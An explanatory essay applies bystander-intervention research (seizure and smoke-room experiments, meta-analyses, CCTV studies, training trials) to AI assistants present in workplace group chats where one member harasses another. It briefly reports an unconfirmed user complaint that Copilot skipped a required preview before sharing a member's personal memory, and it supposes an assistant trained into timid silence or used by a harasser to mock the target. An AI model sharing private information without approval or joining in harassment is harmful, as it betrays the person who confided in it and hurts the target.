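# Bystander intervention research and AI assistants in group chats

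## Harassment in a shared chat and what an AI present can do

Bystander intervention is when someone who witnesses harm to another person steps in to stop it or to help. Social psychologists began studying it in the 1960s, after a newspaper wrongly reported that 38 people had witnessed the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and done nothing. Their first experiments used staged emergencies, such as a room filling with smoke. Later researchers studied street fights, sexual harassment and online abuse. Companies have since put AI assistants into group chats, where one member may harass another while an assistant is present. Nearly all the research concerns human witnesses, so it is unclear how much of it applies to AI assistants.

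A shared chat is a message thread in which several people and an AI assistant can read and post. The harasser is the member whose messages demean, threaten or exclude the target, and the term describes that person's conduct in one incident, not their character. The target is the person the harassment is aimed at. A bystander is someone who witnesses the harassment but is neither the harasser nor the target.

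In a hypothetical case, six colleagues use such a chat to plan their firm's stand at a trade fair. Marta, who grew up abroad, sends a voice note about the banners. Colin types her sentence back, spelled the way he hears it. Marta writes, "Please don't do that, I don't like it." The next morning she sends another note, and Colin does it again at greater length. Jess and Tom put laughing faces under his message. Anil and Ruth read it and write nothing. Ruth had added an AI assistant a week earlier to keep the task list, and it is still in the chat. Their manager is not a member.

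Jess, Tom, Anil and Ruth are all bystanders, including the two who laughed. Jess may find Colin funny or may be hiding her discomfort, and her laughing face doesn't show which.

### Five steps from seeing to helping

Bibb Latané and John Darley, the psychologists who ran the early experiments, described helping as a sequence of five steps. A witness who gets stuck at any step does not help. Each step has an equivalent in the trade-fair chat.

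1. Notice. Anil muted the thread and skims 80 unread messages at the end of the day. He could easily scroll past Colin's.
2. See that help is needed. Ruth reads every word, then sees two laughing faces and wonders whether this is an old joke that Marta shares.
3. Accept responsibility. Ruth decides that it is not a joke, but Tom sits beside Marta and knows her better, so surely he will say something. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility: each witness feels less obliged to act because others could.
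4. Know what to do. Ruth now feels that it falls to her. She cannot tell whether to answer Colin in front of everyone or write to Marta alone.
5. Act. She types a reply to Colin, pictures the next four weeks of working with him, and deletes it.

From Marta's side, all five failures look identical. She sees a chat in which two people laughed and nobody objected.

### The tactics

Training programmes concentrate on the fourth step and teach witnesses a few ways to respond, usually direct, distract, delegate and delay. Right To Be, a non-profit that campaigns against harassment, expanded an earlier set of three from the bystander programme Green Dot and also teaches a fifth, document. PEN America, an organisation of writers, adapted the five for online abuse.

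| Tactic | What the bystander does | A message Ruth could send | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Addresses the harasser or names the behaviour during the incident | "Colin, Marta asked you to stop. Please leave her accent alone." | Everyone |
| Distract | Interrupts the incident by changing the subject or the activity, without accusing anyone | "Marta, did the printer confirm the banner size? I need it by four." | Everyone |
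| Delegate | Gets help from someone better placed to act, such as a group administrator | "Colin is still mimicking Marta's accent after she asked him to stop. Could you speak to him today?" | The manager |
| Delay | Checks in with the target after the incident | "I saw what Colin wrote and it wasn't okay. Is there anything you'd like me to do?" | Marta |
| Document | Keeps a record of the incident for the target | "I have screenshots from yesterday and today. Do you want them, or shall I delete them?" | Marta |

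Direct intervention comes with the strongest warnings. Right To Be recommends it only when the bystander and the target are both physically safe, escalation seems unlikely, and the bystander can tell whether the target wants someone to speak up. In a chat, the first two conditions are usually easy to judge and the last two are hard. Escalation means that the harassment grows, spreads or turns to new victims after somebody intervenes. Backlash is hostility towards the person or system that intervened, or their loss of standing. To lower both risks, Right To Be advises making a short statement and not debating. If Colin argues, Ruth should turn her attention to Marta. PEN America adds that the message should condemn the behaviour and not the person. It also counts counterspeech, a public reply that opposes a hateful or abusive message, as direct intervention.

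A bystander using distraction ignores the harasser and talks to the target about something unrelated, never mentioning the harassment, so nobody needs to know they intervened. PEN America's online versions include upvoting the target's original post and burying the abuse under memes. The memes would look strange in a thread of six people, where a question about banners is enough. PEN America also classes reporting abuse to the platform as distraction, but reporting means asking somebody else to act, so it fits delegation better.

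The remaining three tactics leave more of the decision to the target. Right To Be tells bystanders who delegate not to call the police unless the target has explicitly asked them to, because some people have good reason to fear the police. A formal complaint to a personnel department is less serious, but it can also start a process that Marta never chose. Under the stricter rule for documentation, a bystander should record only if somebody is already helping, and should never post the record without the target's permission. PEN America warns that screenshots can hurt the target a second time, and suggests putting them in a folder that she can open or ignore. It also advises asking the target what she wants before doing anything public, since some people would rather let the matter die down.

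Right To Be notes in its guide to intervening online that a bystander there can more easily check in with a target without the harasser noticing, and that abuse can quickly turn on anyone who intervenes publicly. All of this is practitioners' advice. Right To Be describes the tactics as designed to be safe and not to escalate, but that doesn't show that they achieve this. The advice also assumes a human bystander. An assistant can't be physically attacked, so one of the four safety questions doesn't apply. However, several of Right To Be's distractions ask the bystander to pretend, for instance to be lost or to recognise the target as an old friend, which an assistant can't do convincingly when everyone knows it is software.

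### Assistants in group chats, 2025 to late 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a pilot on 13 November 2025 in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. A week later the company extended it worldwide to all logged-in users on its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Up to 20 people could join a chat by link. OpenAI said that it had taught the model "new social behaviors": ChatGPT followed the conversation and replied or stayed quiet according to context, although any member could summon it by name. It could also react to messages with emoji. Members could give it custom instructions for each group, and they could remove anyone except the chat's creator. In the trade-fair group, Ruth could have removed Colin, but Colin could also have removed Marta.

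The experiment lasted less than eight months. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to create or join a group chat since 9 July 2026. Existing groups in the United Kingdom are read-only, and groups elsewhere can keep posting as long as messaging stays enabled. OpenAI said it was retiring the feature for simplicity and was still looking for ways to make ChatGPT more collaborative.

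At the end of 2026, most assistants in shared chats wait for somebody to call them. WhatsApp members do this by typing @Meta AI. Meta can then read only the messages that mention the assistant or that someone deliberately shares with it, according to the WhatsApp help pages that the fact-checking site Factly consulted in December 2025. Webwise, an Irish internet-safety body, describes the same limit. Users can also block Meta AI from a particular chat with the Advanced Chat Privacy setting (heise online, *WhatsApp function enables AI deactivation in chats*). On 24 November 2026 Meta began adding Muse, a more advanced assistant, to Instagram's direct messages, starting with a handful of countries. Members of a group conversation call it by typing @Muse, and it can summarise the group's messages (OhMyGeek!, *Muse ahora está en Instagram*, 2026). Meta says that it shares and sends nothing without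 the user's approval (ETV Bharat, *Instagram Adds Muse AI Agent To DMs*, 2026).

Workplace tools work in much the same way. Microsoft lets users add its assistant Copilot to any group chat in Teams, where each member can put requests to it (Herskowitz, 2025, *Introducing Teams Mode for Microsoft 365 Copilot*). It posts a welcome message on arrival and everyone sees its answers, so members know it is there (Windows Report, *Microsoft Teams Now Lets You Add Copilot to Group Chats*). At the 2026 Dreamforce conference, Slack presented a version of its assistant Slackbot that a user can tag into a channel, though Slack lists the feature as an early pilot. Slack has also brought AI coding agents into channels where a whole team can watch and steer them (Nuñez, 2026, *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*). By contrast, Google's Ask Gemini, which began reaching Google Chat in late August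 2026 (Collab365, *Google moves Gemini into Chat and retires the side panel*), is more a private reader than a member of the group, since Google says it finds answers and summarises conversations for the person who asks.

Two workplace products post without being asked. One is Microsoft's Facilitator, an agent that a user has to switch on for a meeting. It already posts reminders in the meeting chat at the halfway point and before the end, according to *New Facilitator agent experience in Microsoft Teams*. From February 2027 it should also answer factual questions that participants leave unanswered. Microsoft expects it to do this less than once per meeting, according to *Facilitator proactively detects and resolves knowledge gaps in meetings* (2026).

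Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched for Slack in June 2026, goes further with an optional "ambient" mode. In this mode, Anthropic's Claude model volunteers information and follows up on what the company describes as unresolved threads that have gone quiet. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate* identified this mode as what separates the product from a conventional chatbot. UC Today's *Claude Tag Lands in Slack* reported that Anthropic advised teams to leave the mode off until they understood how it behaves.

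Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) describes a revision made in August. Until then, a small classifier had looked at each new message by itself and decided whether Claude should act. Anthropic removed it. Claude now reads across the channel, along with its memory and any standing instructions, and then replies in the channel, opens a thread for longer work, passes the message to work already under way, or says nothing. Anthropic grades these choices against a rubric that covers how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is in it, and whether a person is better suited to respond. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude became roughly 30% better at judging when to speak. The worked example in the announcement is about two engineers chasing the same software bug, and nothing in it deals with how members treat each other.

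### What an assistant could see and do in Marta's chat

An assistant like WhatsApp's would receive only messages that mention it by name and whatever the sender chose to share, so it would not see Colin's imitations, Marta's request or the laughing faces unless somebody shared them. An assistant like Muse could summarise the thread, but only if somebody asked.

The old Claude Tag design shows a subtler problem. A classifier that reads one message at a time would treat Colin's second imitation as an oddly spelled line about banners. It is harassment mostly because Marta had asked him to stop in the message before it. An assistant that can read the whole channel can at least connect the two messages. It may still miss the laughing-face reactions, which it receives only if the chat software passes them on.

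The assistant also lacks context from outside the thread. It cannot know whether Colin and Marta traded such jokes happily for years, whether he decides on her promotion, or what he said to her in the corridor. Memory across conversations would help a little, but products differ on it. ChatGPT's group chats neither used nor stored personal memory, so if a member had mocked somebody in one group, ChatGPT would have had no record of it in the next. Claude Tag keeps memory for each channel and workspace, which administrators can read, edit and delete, according to Anthropic's *What is Claude Tag?*.

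Every assistant in this group can post to the whole chat, which reaches the most people. Some can also react with an emoji, which is quieter but easy to misread. Private messages are less certain. Members can open a private conversation with Claude in Slack, so Marta could ask it for advice there, but she would have to start the conversation. Copilot has a narrower private channel. Before it posts an answer that may draw on one member's personal memory, it is supposed to show that member a preview and wait for approval. A user commenting under Herskowitz's announcement complained that Copilot had skipped this step. Nobody has confirmed the complaint, but a target who confides in an assistant would want to be sure that it won't share private information with the group.

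Workplace software can often be given permission to message an administrator, which would make delegation possible. However, the alerts that Anthropic documents for Claude Tag notify administrators about spending, when it reaches 75% and 95% of a limit, and not about conduct.

Colin can use the assistant too. If it answers anyone who calls it, he can ask it to write the next line in Marta's accent. OpenAI equipped ChatGPT to make "fun personalized images" from members' profile photos. If the assistant objects, he may be able to silence it, because any member of a channel can turn off Claude's automatic replies.

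Software therefore stalls at different steps in Latané and Darley's sequence than people do. Ruth noticed the harassment at once but lost her nerve at the end. Fear won't stop an assistant, but the assistant may never notice the harassment. Claude Tag, for example, stops following a channel closely after repeatedly finding nothing to add, and a chat full of banter looks like that kind of channel. Whether an assistant accepts responsibility depends on how the vendor and the customer have defined its job. Anthropic's rubric includes whether a person is better suited to respond, and Marta's chat has four such people, though two of them are laughing.

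## Laboratory experiments and camera footage on whether witnesses help

A 1964 New York Times story prompted the first bystander experiments. It reported that 38 neighbours had watched Kitty Genovese's murder for more than half an hour and that none had phoned the police. Commentators blamed alienation, moral decay and life in big cities. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) repeated the newspaper's account but explained it differently. Each neighbour could see lights and figures in other windows, so each knew that others were watching, but none could tell what the others were doing. Darley and Latané argued that a decent person in that position may leave helping to somebody else.

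The psychologists Rachel Manning, Mark Levine and Alan Collins searched the archives in 2007 and found no evidence that 38 people saw Kitty Genovese's murder or that the neighbours did nothing. Darley and Latané's explanation doesn't depend on the story, because they tested it in a laboratory. But the story caused a lasting misunderstanding of the experiments. It describes a whole neighbourhood failing to help, while the experiments mostly measured one person at a time. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues complain in *Would I be Helped?* that readers came away believing a victim in a crowd will rarely get help.

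### The seizure experiment

Darley and Latané recruited 72 introductory psychology students at New York University, 59 of them women. An assistant put each student alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone. Over the intercom, the experimenter explained that the students would discuss the personal problems of college life. He said they would stay anonymous to avoid embarrassment and that he would not listen in. Each person would talk for about two minutes, and only one microphone would be live at a time. In fact, every voice except the student's own came from a tape.

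The first voice was a young man who said that he found it hard to adjust to New York and, with obvious embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. The other voices followed, and the real student usually spoke last. On his second turn, the young man spoke calmly at first, then began to stammer, asked for help, said he was going to die, choked and went quiet. The student could not talk to the other listeners or find out whether any of them had gone for help. The researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room and ended the experiment after six minutes.

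They varied the number of other people who seemed to be listening.

| Supposed size of the discussion group | Witnesses, including the student | Students tested | Went for help before the voice cut off | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 3 | 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 6 | 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who believed that nobody else could hear eventually went for help, compared with 62% of those who believed they were in a group of six. No student who had not gone for help within the first three minutes did so in the remaining three. The samples were small, and the 31% is four students out of thirteen, so the direction of the difference deserves more weight than the exact percentages.

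Few other factors made a difference. Men responded about as fast as women. Students were no quicker when the other listener was a man, a woman or a premedical student who worked in an emergency ward, although the premedical student was the other listener for only five of them. Scores on questionnaires about alienation, social responsibility and the need for approval did not predict who would help.

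The students who stayed put were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked the experimenter whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students had never decided against helping and were still torn between guilt at doing nothing and fear of making fools of themselves. Students in the larger groups said that knowing about the other listeners had made no difference to what they did, but the table suggests otherwise. This is a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask people why they did or didn't step in.

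The only way to help in this experiment was to walk down the corridor and tell somebody. Darley and Latané called this "reportorial" intervention, and bystander trainers now call it delegating. There was no harasser to confront. The closest equivalent in Marta's chat is Ruth writing to the manager.

### The smoke-filled room

In a second experiment from the same period, Latané and Darley let witnesses see each other. According to the textbook used by Central New Mexico Community College, participants filled in questionnaires in a small room, either alone or with two other people. After a few minutes, the experimenters pumped white smoke through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room.

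Three-quarters of the participants who were alone reported the smoke, according to a Macmillan psychology textbook. When three real participants sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups. In another version, the other people in the room were actors, told to glance at the smoke, shrug and go back to the form, and to say "I dunno" if the participant asked about it. Only one of ten participants reported the smoke. The other nine stayed for the full six minutes and kept working on their questionnaires while they coughed, rubbed their eyes and waved the fumes away, according to the researchers' description quoted in Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*.

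The groups also took longer to notice the smoke, up to 20 seconds compared with about five for people on their own. Latané and Darley thought this was because people in company avoid staring around the room out of politeness. In the groups that reported nothing, nobody suggested there might be a fire, and some people thought the air conditioning was leaking.

Here the participants were in danger themselves, or should have thought so, and they still sat there. That is hard to explain by indifference to a stranger.

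### Three reasons for holding back

Simply Psychology's *Bystander Effect In Psychology* describes three processes, eventually named by Latané and Darley, that keep a witness from helping. One, diffusion of responsibility, led Ruth to leave the matter to Tom. Evaluation apprehension is the fear of being judged, for instance for making a fuss about nothing. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when each witness is privately unsure but looks calm, and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

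The two experiments differ in which of these they allow.

| Mechanism | What Ruth might think | Seizure experiment | Smoke-filled room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | "Tom will say something." | Present | Present |
| Fear of being judged | "They'll say I can't take a joke." | Weak, since no other listener could watch the student | Present |
| Reading others' calm | "Nobody else seems bothered." | Absent, since the student could not see or hear any reaction | Present |

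The seizure experiment therefore comes close to isolating diffusion of responsibility. Merely believing that there were other witnesses slowed the students down. Some fear of embarrassment remained, because leaving the room meant facing the experimenter, but that was equally true of the students who believed they were the only witness.

The version of the smoke study with the shrugging actors gives the most striking evidence about the effect of other people's calm, but it doesn't isolate that effect. Participants could also have expected someone else to report the smoke or worried about looking like cowards. Neither experiment isolates the fear of being judged, which would require a witness whom others can see but who cannot see them.

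How a witness interprets the scene strongly affects whether they help, even when there is no group to copy. In the 1970s, Lance Shotland and Margaret Straw staged a fight between a man and a woman and changed only what the woman shouted. When she shouted that she didn't know the man, 65% of bystanders intervened. When she shouted that she didn't know why she had ever married him, 19% did. Bystanders who heard the second version seem to have considered the attack a private matter. Colin and Marta are longtime colleagues, so a witness could make the same mistake about them.

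A shared chat resembles both experiments. Like the student with the headphones, Ruth can't see Anil's face or know whether Tom has written to Marta privately. But she can see two laughing emojis under Colin's message, and these influence her as the shrugs did in the smoke-filled room. All three mechanisms could therefore operate in Marta's chat. Researchers have also repeated the bystander experiments online.

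### What forty years of experiments add up to

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) is a meta-analysis that pooled research from the 1960s to 2010. It covered more than 7,700 participants and 105 estimates of the bystander effect, the finding that a person is less likely to help when others are present. The overall effect was g = −0.35, meaning that a person in company was about a third of a standard deviation less helpful than a person alone. By the usual rough conversion for yes-or-no outcomes, somebody who helps 60% of the time when alone would help about 44% of the time when others are present.

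That is a real but moderate effect, much smaller than the drop from 85% to 31% in the seizure experiment. There was also a lot of variation around the average. Fischer and colleagues found that the effect depended on the situation, even though they used a fixed-effects model, which treats every study as a measurement of one underlying effect.

The bystander effect was weaker when the emergency looked dangerous, when a perpetrator was present, and when helping risked physical harm. Fischer and colleagues explain this with the arousal-cost-reward model, in which people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and with less doubt, are more upset by it, and so help more. When a scene is obviously an emergency, people are less likely to take others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

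Fischer had already tested this in an experiment that the British Psychological Society summarised. Participants watched a man on a screen become aggressive towards a woman. Some watched alone, and others sat with a supposed fellow participant who shrugged and said they didn't want to get involved. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of the lone participants went to help, but only 6% of those in company did. When he was large and frightening, the figures were 44% and 40%. Lone participants were no more willing to help when the man was large, but the companion's reluctance had much less influence.

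Fischer and colleagues also found a smaller bystander effect when the other bystanders could offer physical support, were all men, or knew each other. The effect was smaller, too, when they were real participants rather than actors told to do nothing or people who were only virtually present. Many laboratory experiments used actors told to do nothing, so they may have found a larger effect than they would have with real bystanders, who might speak up.

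In Marta's chat, Colin is present and the bystanders know one another, and both facts should weaken the bystander effect. However, nobody is in physical danger, speaking up would probably lead to an awkward month at work, and the other witnesses are present only on a screen, all of which should strengthen it. Nobody could tell from the meta-analysis which of these factors would matter more.

Mark Levine and Simon Crowther reported in 2008 that a larger group of bystanders made people less willing to step into a street fight if the bystanders were strangers, and more willing if they were friends. People in a family chat might therefore respond quite differently from people in a project chat of the same size who barely know each other.

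### Conflicts on surveillance video

Laboratory researchers can't ethically stage a real assault, and their groups are usually small. Philpot and colleagues studied camera footage instead. Operators in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England, recorded public conflicts ranging from animated disagreements to serious violence. From 1,225 clips, the researchers kept 219 that clearly showed a conflict between at least two people, with no police or paramedics there at the start.

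Trained coders counted everyone except the two main opponents as a bystander. They counted a bystander as intervening if the person tried to calm things down, for example by making open-handed gestures, blocking one person's path to the other or pulling an aggressor away. Comforting a victim or giving practical help to an injured one also counted.

In 90.9% of the conflicts, at least one bystander intervened. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and almost four intervened. There was no significant difference between the three cities, although people in Cape Town feel much less safe in public. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by 1.10. For example, if a conflict had an 80% chance of drawing an intervention, ten more bystanders would raise it to about 91%.

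The figure is far above some older estimates. Philpot and colleagues mention a study of police files in which bystanders tried to mediate in only 10.8% of incidents, a more recent one with a rate of 73.8%, and observations of bar fights with rates from 26% to 40%. Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019) points out that police files leave out fights that bystanders ended before anybody called the police.

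The 90.9% figure could still be too high. The definition of intervention is generous, although Philpot and colleagues checked 85 clips and found only one in which comforting the victim was all that anyone did. The cameras were mostly in nightlife districts, where many people had probably been drinking. "Bystander" also includes friends who arrived with one of the fighters, and friends have reasons to step in that strangers lack. The figure could also be too low, because the clips have no sound, so the coders missed everyone who only shouted "calm down", and they did not count people who intervened aggressively. The researchers measured attempts to help, whether or not they succeeded.

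Danger seems to affect whether people intervene on real streets, as it does in the laboratory. Lindegaard, Liebst and colleagues (2022) examined 80 conflicts on surveillance video in *Does Danger Level Affect Bystander Intervention in Real-Life Conflicts?* In an account for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they report that people were more likely to intervene when the conflict was more dangerous. That is a reason for caution about applying the 90.9% to a chat, since Colin's message is easier to misread than a fist fight outside a bar. Marta's chat also has four bystanders, compared with an average of 16 in a street conflict.

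### How each person's chance can fall while the group's chance rises

The laboratory experiments mostly measure how likely a particular witness is to help. Philpot and colleagues used video footage to measure how likely it is that anybody helps, which is what matters to a victim. They say plainly that their study doesn't test the bystander effect.

Suppose that a lone witness acts 60% of the time, and that with five witnesses each one acts only 25% of the time. These rates are assumed, and chosen to make the drop severe. The victim gets no help only if all five fail to act, which has a probability of 0.75⁵, or about 24%. So there is about a 76% chance that at least one acts, compared with 60% for the lone witness. The victim is more likely to get help from five witnesses than from one as long as each of the five has more than about a 17% chance of acting.

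In a footnote to the seizure paper, Darley and Latané gave the chance that at least one person helps as 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is each person's chance of helping and n is the number of people.

| Case | Witnesses | Each one's chance of acting | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rates | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Assumed rates | 5 | 25% | 76% |
| Seizure, before the voice cut off | 1 | 85% | 85% |
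| Seizure, before the voice cut off | 2 | 62% | 86% |
| Seizure, before the voice cut off | 5 | 31% | 84% |

The man on the tape would have been about equally likely to get help in all three cases, but he would have waited longer for it when there were more witnesses. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, he had about a 50% chance of help from a single witness and none from five. This difference disappeared after the first minute.

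All of this assumes that the witnesses decide independently, meaning that one's actions don't affect another's. That was true by design in the seizure experiment, where each student sat alone, but it's often false elsewhere. If the five imaginary witnesses always copied each other, they would all act or all do nothing, and the victim's chance of getting help would be 25%.

The assumption that people decide independently can fail badly, as it did in the smoke-filled room. If three people each had the lone participant's 75% chance of reporting the smoke and decided independently, somebody would report it about 98% of the time. Somebody reported it in 38% of the groups, a lower rate than for one person alone. The essay *Bystander Apathy* uses these figures to argue that as a group grows, both its individual members and the group as a whole become less likely to act. Latané and Darley also wrote,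 in a passage quoted by Skeptoid, that a victim may be more likely to get help when fewer people are available. The evidence supports this claim for people who sit in one room and watch each other stay calm, but the claim is wrong as a general rule about groups.

Philpot and colleagues cite Daniel Stalder's reanalysis of a 1981 review of the early experiments. The review covered 56 studies, according to Barleben and O'Mahony in *Bystander Effect*. Stalder found that larger groups provided more help when the bystanders were apart but knew of one another's presence.

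The street footage can serve as a rough check. On average, almost four of some 16 bystanders intervened, or about 23%. If 16 people decided independently at that rate, somebody would step in more than 98% of the time. In the footage, somebody did so 90.9% of the time. Part of the gap must come from the uneven size of the crowds, since a conflict with three onlookers is much less likely to draw a helper than one with thirty. Some of it may come from bystanders taking their cue from each other, whether to help or to hold back.

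If each of the four bystanders in Marta's chat had a 25% chance of objecting, there would be a 68% chance that at least one did. But Jess and Tom have already laughed at the joke, so it would be awkward for them to object a minute later. If only Anil and Ruth might realistically speak up, the chance falls to 44%, which is below the 60% assumed for a single witness. A small group has few other people who could object, so each one who joins in with the harasser makes the target much less likely to get help.

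### Injuries to people who step in

The same research group then looked at what happened to the helpers. For *Cross-National CCTV Footage Shows Low Victimization Risk for Bystander Interveners*, Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2020) coded 93 of the 219 clips in detail. Of the 337 bystanders who only tried to calm things down, 12 (3.6%) were physically attacked, compared with one of the 602 who stayed out of it. Six of the 12 took a single hit and five took several shoves. Nobody who intervened was head-butted or attacked with a weapon.

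The severity of the fight didn't predict whether a helper would get hurt, but knowing one of the people involved did to some degree. The researchers estimated a 5% risk for bystanders who knew somebody in the conflict and 2% for those who didn't. They call this finding only moderately robust, partly because coders had to guess from silent video who knew whom, and they disagreed in about a quarter of cases.

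The risk was higher in other studies. In police-reported assaults in Copenhagen, which are more serious on average, it was just over one in ten for bystanders who only tried to calm things down. In one survey, 17.8% of people who intervened in sexual assaults suffered harm or threats. In another study, about a third of those who intervened in sexual violence got a negative reaction from the perpetrator, but this included perpetrators who were merely upset with them.

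That broad definition is probably closer to what Ruth fears than anything in the camera footage. Nobody can shove her in a chat, but Colin may insult her or be cold to her for the rest of the project. Liebst and colleagues could not record scolding or threats because their clips had no sound, and they say this probably led them to underestimate how often helpers suffer. The low 3.6% figure is therefore no guide to the risk of backlash in a text chat. The hint that acquaintances run more risk is relevant here because everyone in Marta's chat knows Colin.

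### Which mechanisms could affect an AI

An assistant can't be physically hurt or lose face, so fear of being judged can't hold it back as it does Ruth. But its developer could lose a customer if the assistant wrongly accused one of the customer's employees of harassment, and might train it to be timid for that reason. That timidity would look much like embarrassment from the outside.

Diffusion of responsibility can also arise without any feelings. Anthropic's rubric for Claude takes into account whether a person is better placed to respond. If an assistant stayed quiet whenever that was true, it would rarely speak in a chat with four human bystanders, because one of them would nearly always be better placed. If Ruth leaves it to Tom, Tom leaves it to Ruth and the assistant leaves it to both, Marta is no better off than she was without the assistant. In the formula, a witness that always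 defers to the others has a P of zero and adds nothing.

An assistant could instead wait a while and then act if nobody else has. The seizure experiment gives some support for a short wait, since 95% of the students who ever went for help did so in the first half of the time available. But its timings don't apply to a group chat, because the students heard the emergency as it happened, whereas Anil may not open the chat until the evening.

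The mechanism most likely to carry over to AI assistants is taking other people's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, although this is an inference from experiments on humans. An assistant that interprets Colin's message from the rest of the thread will find two laughing faces and no objection from anyone except Marta. It could reasonably conclude that these colleagues normally talk this way, much as the smoke groups concluded that the air conditioning was responsible. Silence is particularly weak evidence that people are unconcerned. Students who stayed in the room during the seizure experiment could have seemed indifferent, but their hands were trembling. Marta's request to Colin is much stronger evidence than the silence of Anil and Ruth.

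The assistant's silence can also mislead the humans. Suppose Ruth is still unsure about Colin's second imitation when the assistant posts a cheerful update to the task list directly underneath it. The actors in the smoke-filled room behaved similarly when they glanced up and went back to their questionnaires. Experiments with an AI or a robot in the group could test whether people take cues from software in this way, or feel less responsible because it is there.

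## Training programmes and targets' own accounts of what helped

The usual list of tactics began with Green Dot, a US violence-prevention programme that Dorothy Edwards founded. According to the Clearinghouse for Military Family Readiness, it started in 2006 at the University of Kentucky. The name comes from an imagined campus map that shows violent acts as red dots and bystanders' efforts against violence as green ones. Green Dot taught students three ways to step in: direct, delegate and distract. Middlebury, a college in Vermont, calls these a toolbox and tells students they can say no to violence "in a way that works best for you".

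That advice makes sense for people. A shy student who would never confront a stranger may still be willing to interrupt with a question, and trainers would rather she did that than nothing. But the list was meant to help each bystander find something she could bring herself to do, which may not be what would help the target most. An assistant isn't shy, so what would help the target matters much more for it.

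Hollaback!, now called Right To Be, campaigned against street harassment and collected people's stories of it online. The group wrote in Feministing's *I've Got Your Back* (2011) that over 15% of those stories mentioned bystanders who did nothing, and that this silence left targets wondering whether people blamed them. In 2012 it joined Green Dot in a campaign that told witnesses to ask the target if they were OK and if they needed anything. Emily May, the group's executive director, said people imagine that intervening means swooping down like a superhero and beating everyone up, which is "actually the worst thing you can do" (AFRO's *Bystanders It's Time to Step Up and End Street Harassment*).

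In 2015, Right To Be added "delay", which includes asking the target "Are you OK?", to Green Dot's three tactics. It added "document" in 2017. In 2020 it began an hour-long course on online harassment with PEN America, according to the text reposted in Chinese Americans for Democracy's *What Are Right To Be's 5Ds?* (2023).

### What the organisations claim

Most claims made for Green Dot concern whole communities. Culture of Respect's *Green Dot*, an entry in a directory of campus programmes, describes the programme's aim as shifting campus culture by training influential members of the community, and rates it "Supported By Evidence". Announcing a lecture by Edwards, Old Dominion University (2017) said Green Dot could change attitudes as much as the movement against drunk driving did, and that more than 200 campuses and every US Air Force base already used it. Green Dot's parent organisation,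 called Alteristic since 2017, collects favourable press coverage. One item reports that fewer University of Wyoming students said they had experienced sexual assault there, though a fall at one university could have many causes.

Right To Be also says that intervening reduces the target's trauma from harassment and slowly changes the culture that allows it. Hollaback!'s older *Employer Guide* cites research with Cornell University to claim that harassment is more likely to stop when bystanders intervene.

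Neither organisation claims to have shown that one tactic works better than another. Right To Be comes closest with its warnings about direct intervention, which are based on its judgement of the risks.

### What trials of training have measured

*Effects of bystander programs on the prevention of sexual assault among adolescents* (Kettrey, Marx and Tanner-Smith, 2019) combined 27 studies of school and college programmes, 21 of them randomised trials. All but two took place in the United States. Each study compared students who took a bystander programme with students who took none. Several outcomes correspond to Latané and Darley's five steps, so the results show roughly which steps training helps with. The differences below are in standard deviations, measured one to four months after the programme.

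| Step | What students reported | Studies | Trained students compared with untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Being aware of people at risk of assault | 3 | 0.04 higher, not significant |
| See that help is needed | Recognising a situation that calls for intervention | 3 | 0.39 higher |
| Accept responsibility | Feeling that it was up to them to act | 3 | 0.32 higher |
| Know what to do | Knowing ways to intervene | 1 | About 0.6 higher |
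| Act | Having intervened | 11 | 0.27 higher |

Training didn't detectably improve the first step, noticing an incident, although people are unlikely to report incidents they didn't notice. It did help at steps where human witnesses hesitate.

Kettrey and colleagues illustrate the last row with a questionnaire that has a maximum score of 49. On that scale, the difference amounts to about five more helpful acts in a month. These include fairly ordinary acts, such as walking home a friend who has drunk too much, so the figure does not mean five interrupted assaults.

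After six months, the effect on reported acts had shrunk to 0.12 and was no longer significant. Only four studies followed students for that long, and their results are compatible with anything from a slight decline to a modest gain. The effect on students' intentions to help lasted better. Their intentions were 0.41 higher than those of untrained students at one to four months, and still 0.23 higher at six months to a year. People who say they would help may therefore not be helping much more often.

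Across six studies, training had no detectable effect on whether students reported committing sexual coercion or abuse themselves. Some early designers had hoped that addressing young men as allies would make them less defensive and so reduce assaults. Kettrey and colleagues suspect that participants saw themselves as potential helpers and never applied the lessons to their own behaviour. The review also did not measure victimisation, so it doesn't show whether anyone was safer.

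Nearly all these results depend on students' own reports, and trained students know which answers the trainers hope for. Kettrey and colleagues also rated about 80% of the randomised trials as at high risk of some further bias, usually because researchers were evaluating programmes they had designed.

Anti-bullying programmes in schools have had similar results. *A Meta-Analysis of School-Based Bullying Prevention Programs' Effects on Bystander Intervention Behavior* (Polanin, Espelage and Pigott, 2012) pooled 12 programmes with 12,874 students and found that they increased bystander intervention by 0.20 standard deviations. The effect was 0.43 in high schools and 0.14 among younger pupils. The programmes did not significantly increase empathy for victims, so greater empathy probably doesn't explain why students intervened more.

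The evidence is weaker for cyberbullying. *A Meta-Analysis of School-Based Cyberbullying Prevention Programs' Impact on Cyber-Bystander Behavior* (Torgal, Espelage and colleagues, 2023) found nine eligible studies and no significant overall effect on whether pupils intervened. Programmes that tried to arouse empathy did better, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding, but with only nine studies the pattern could easily be chance.

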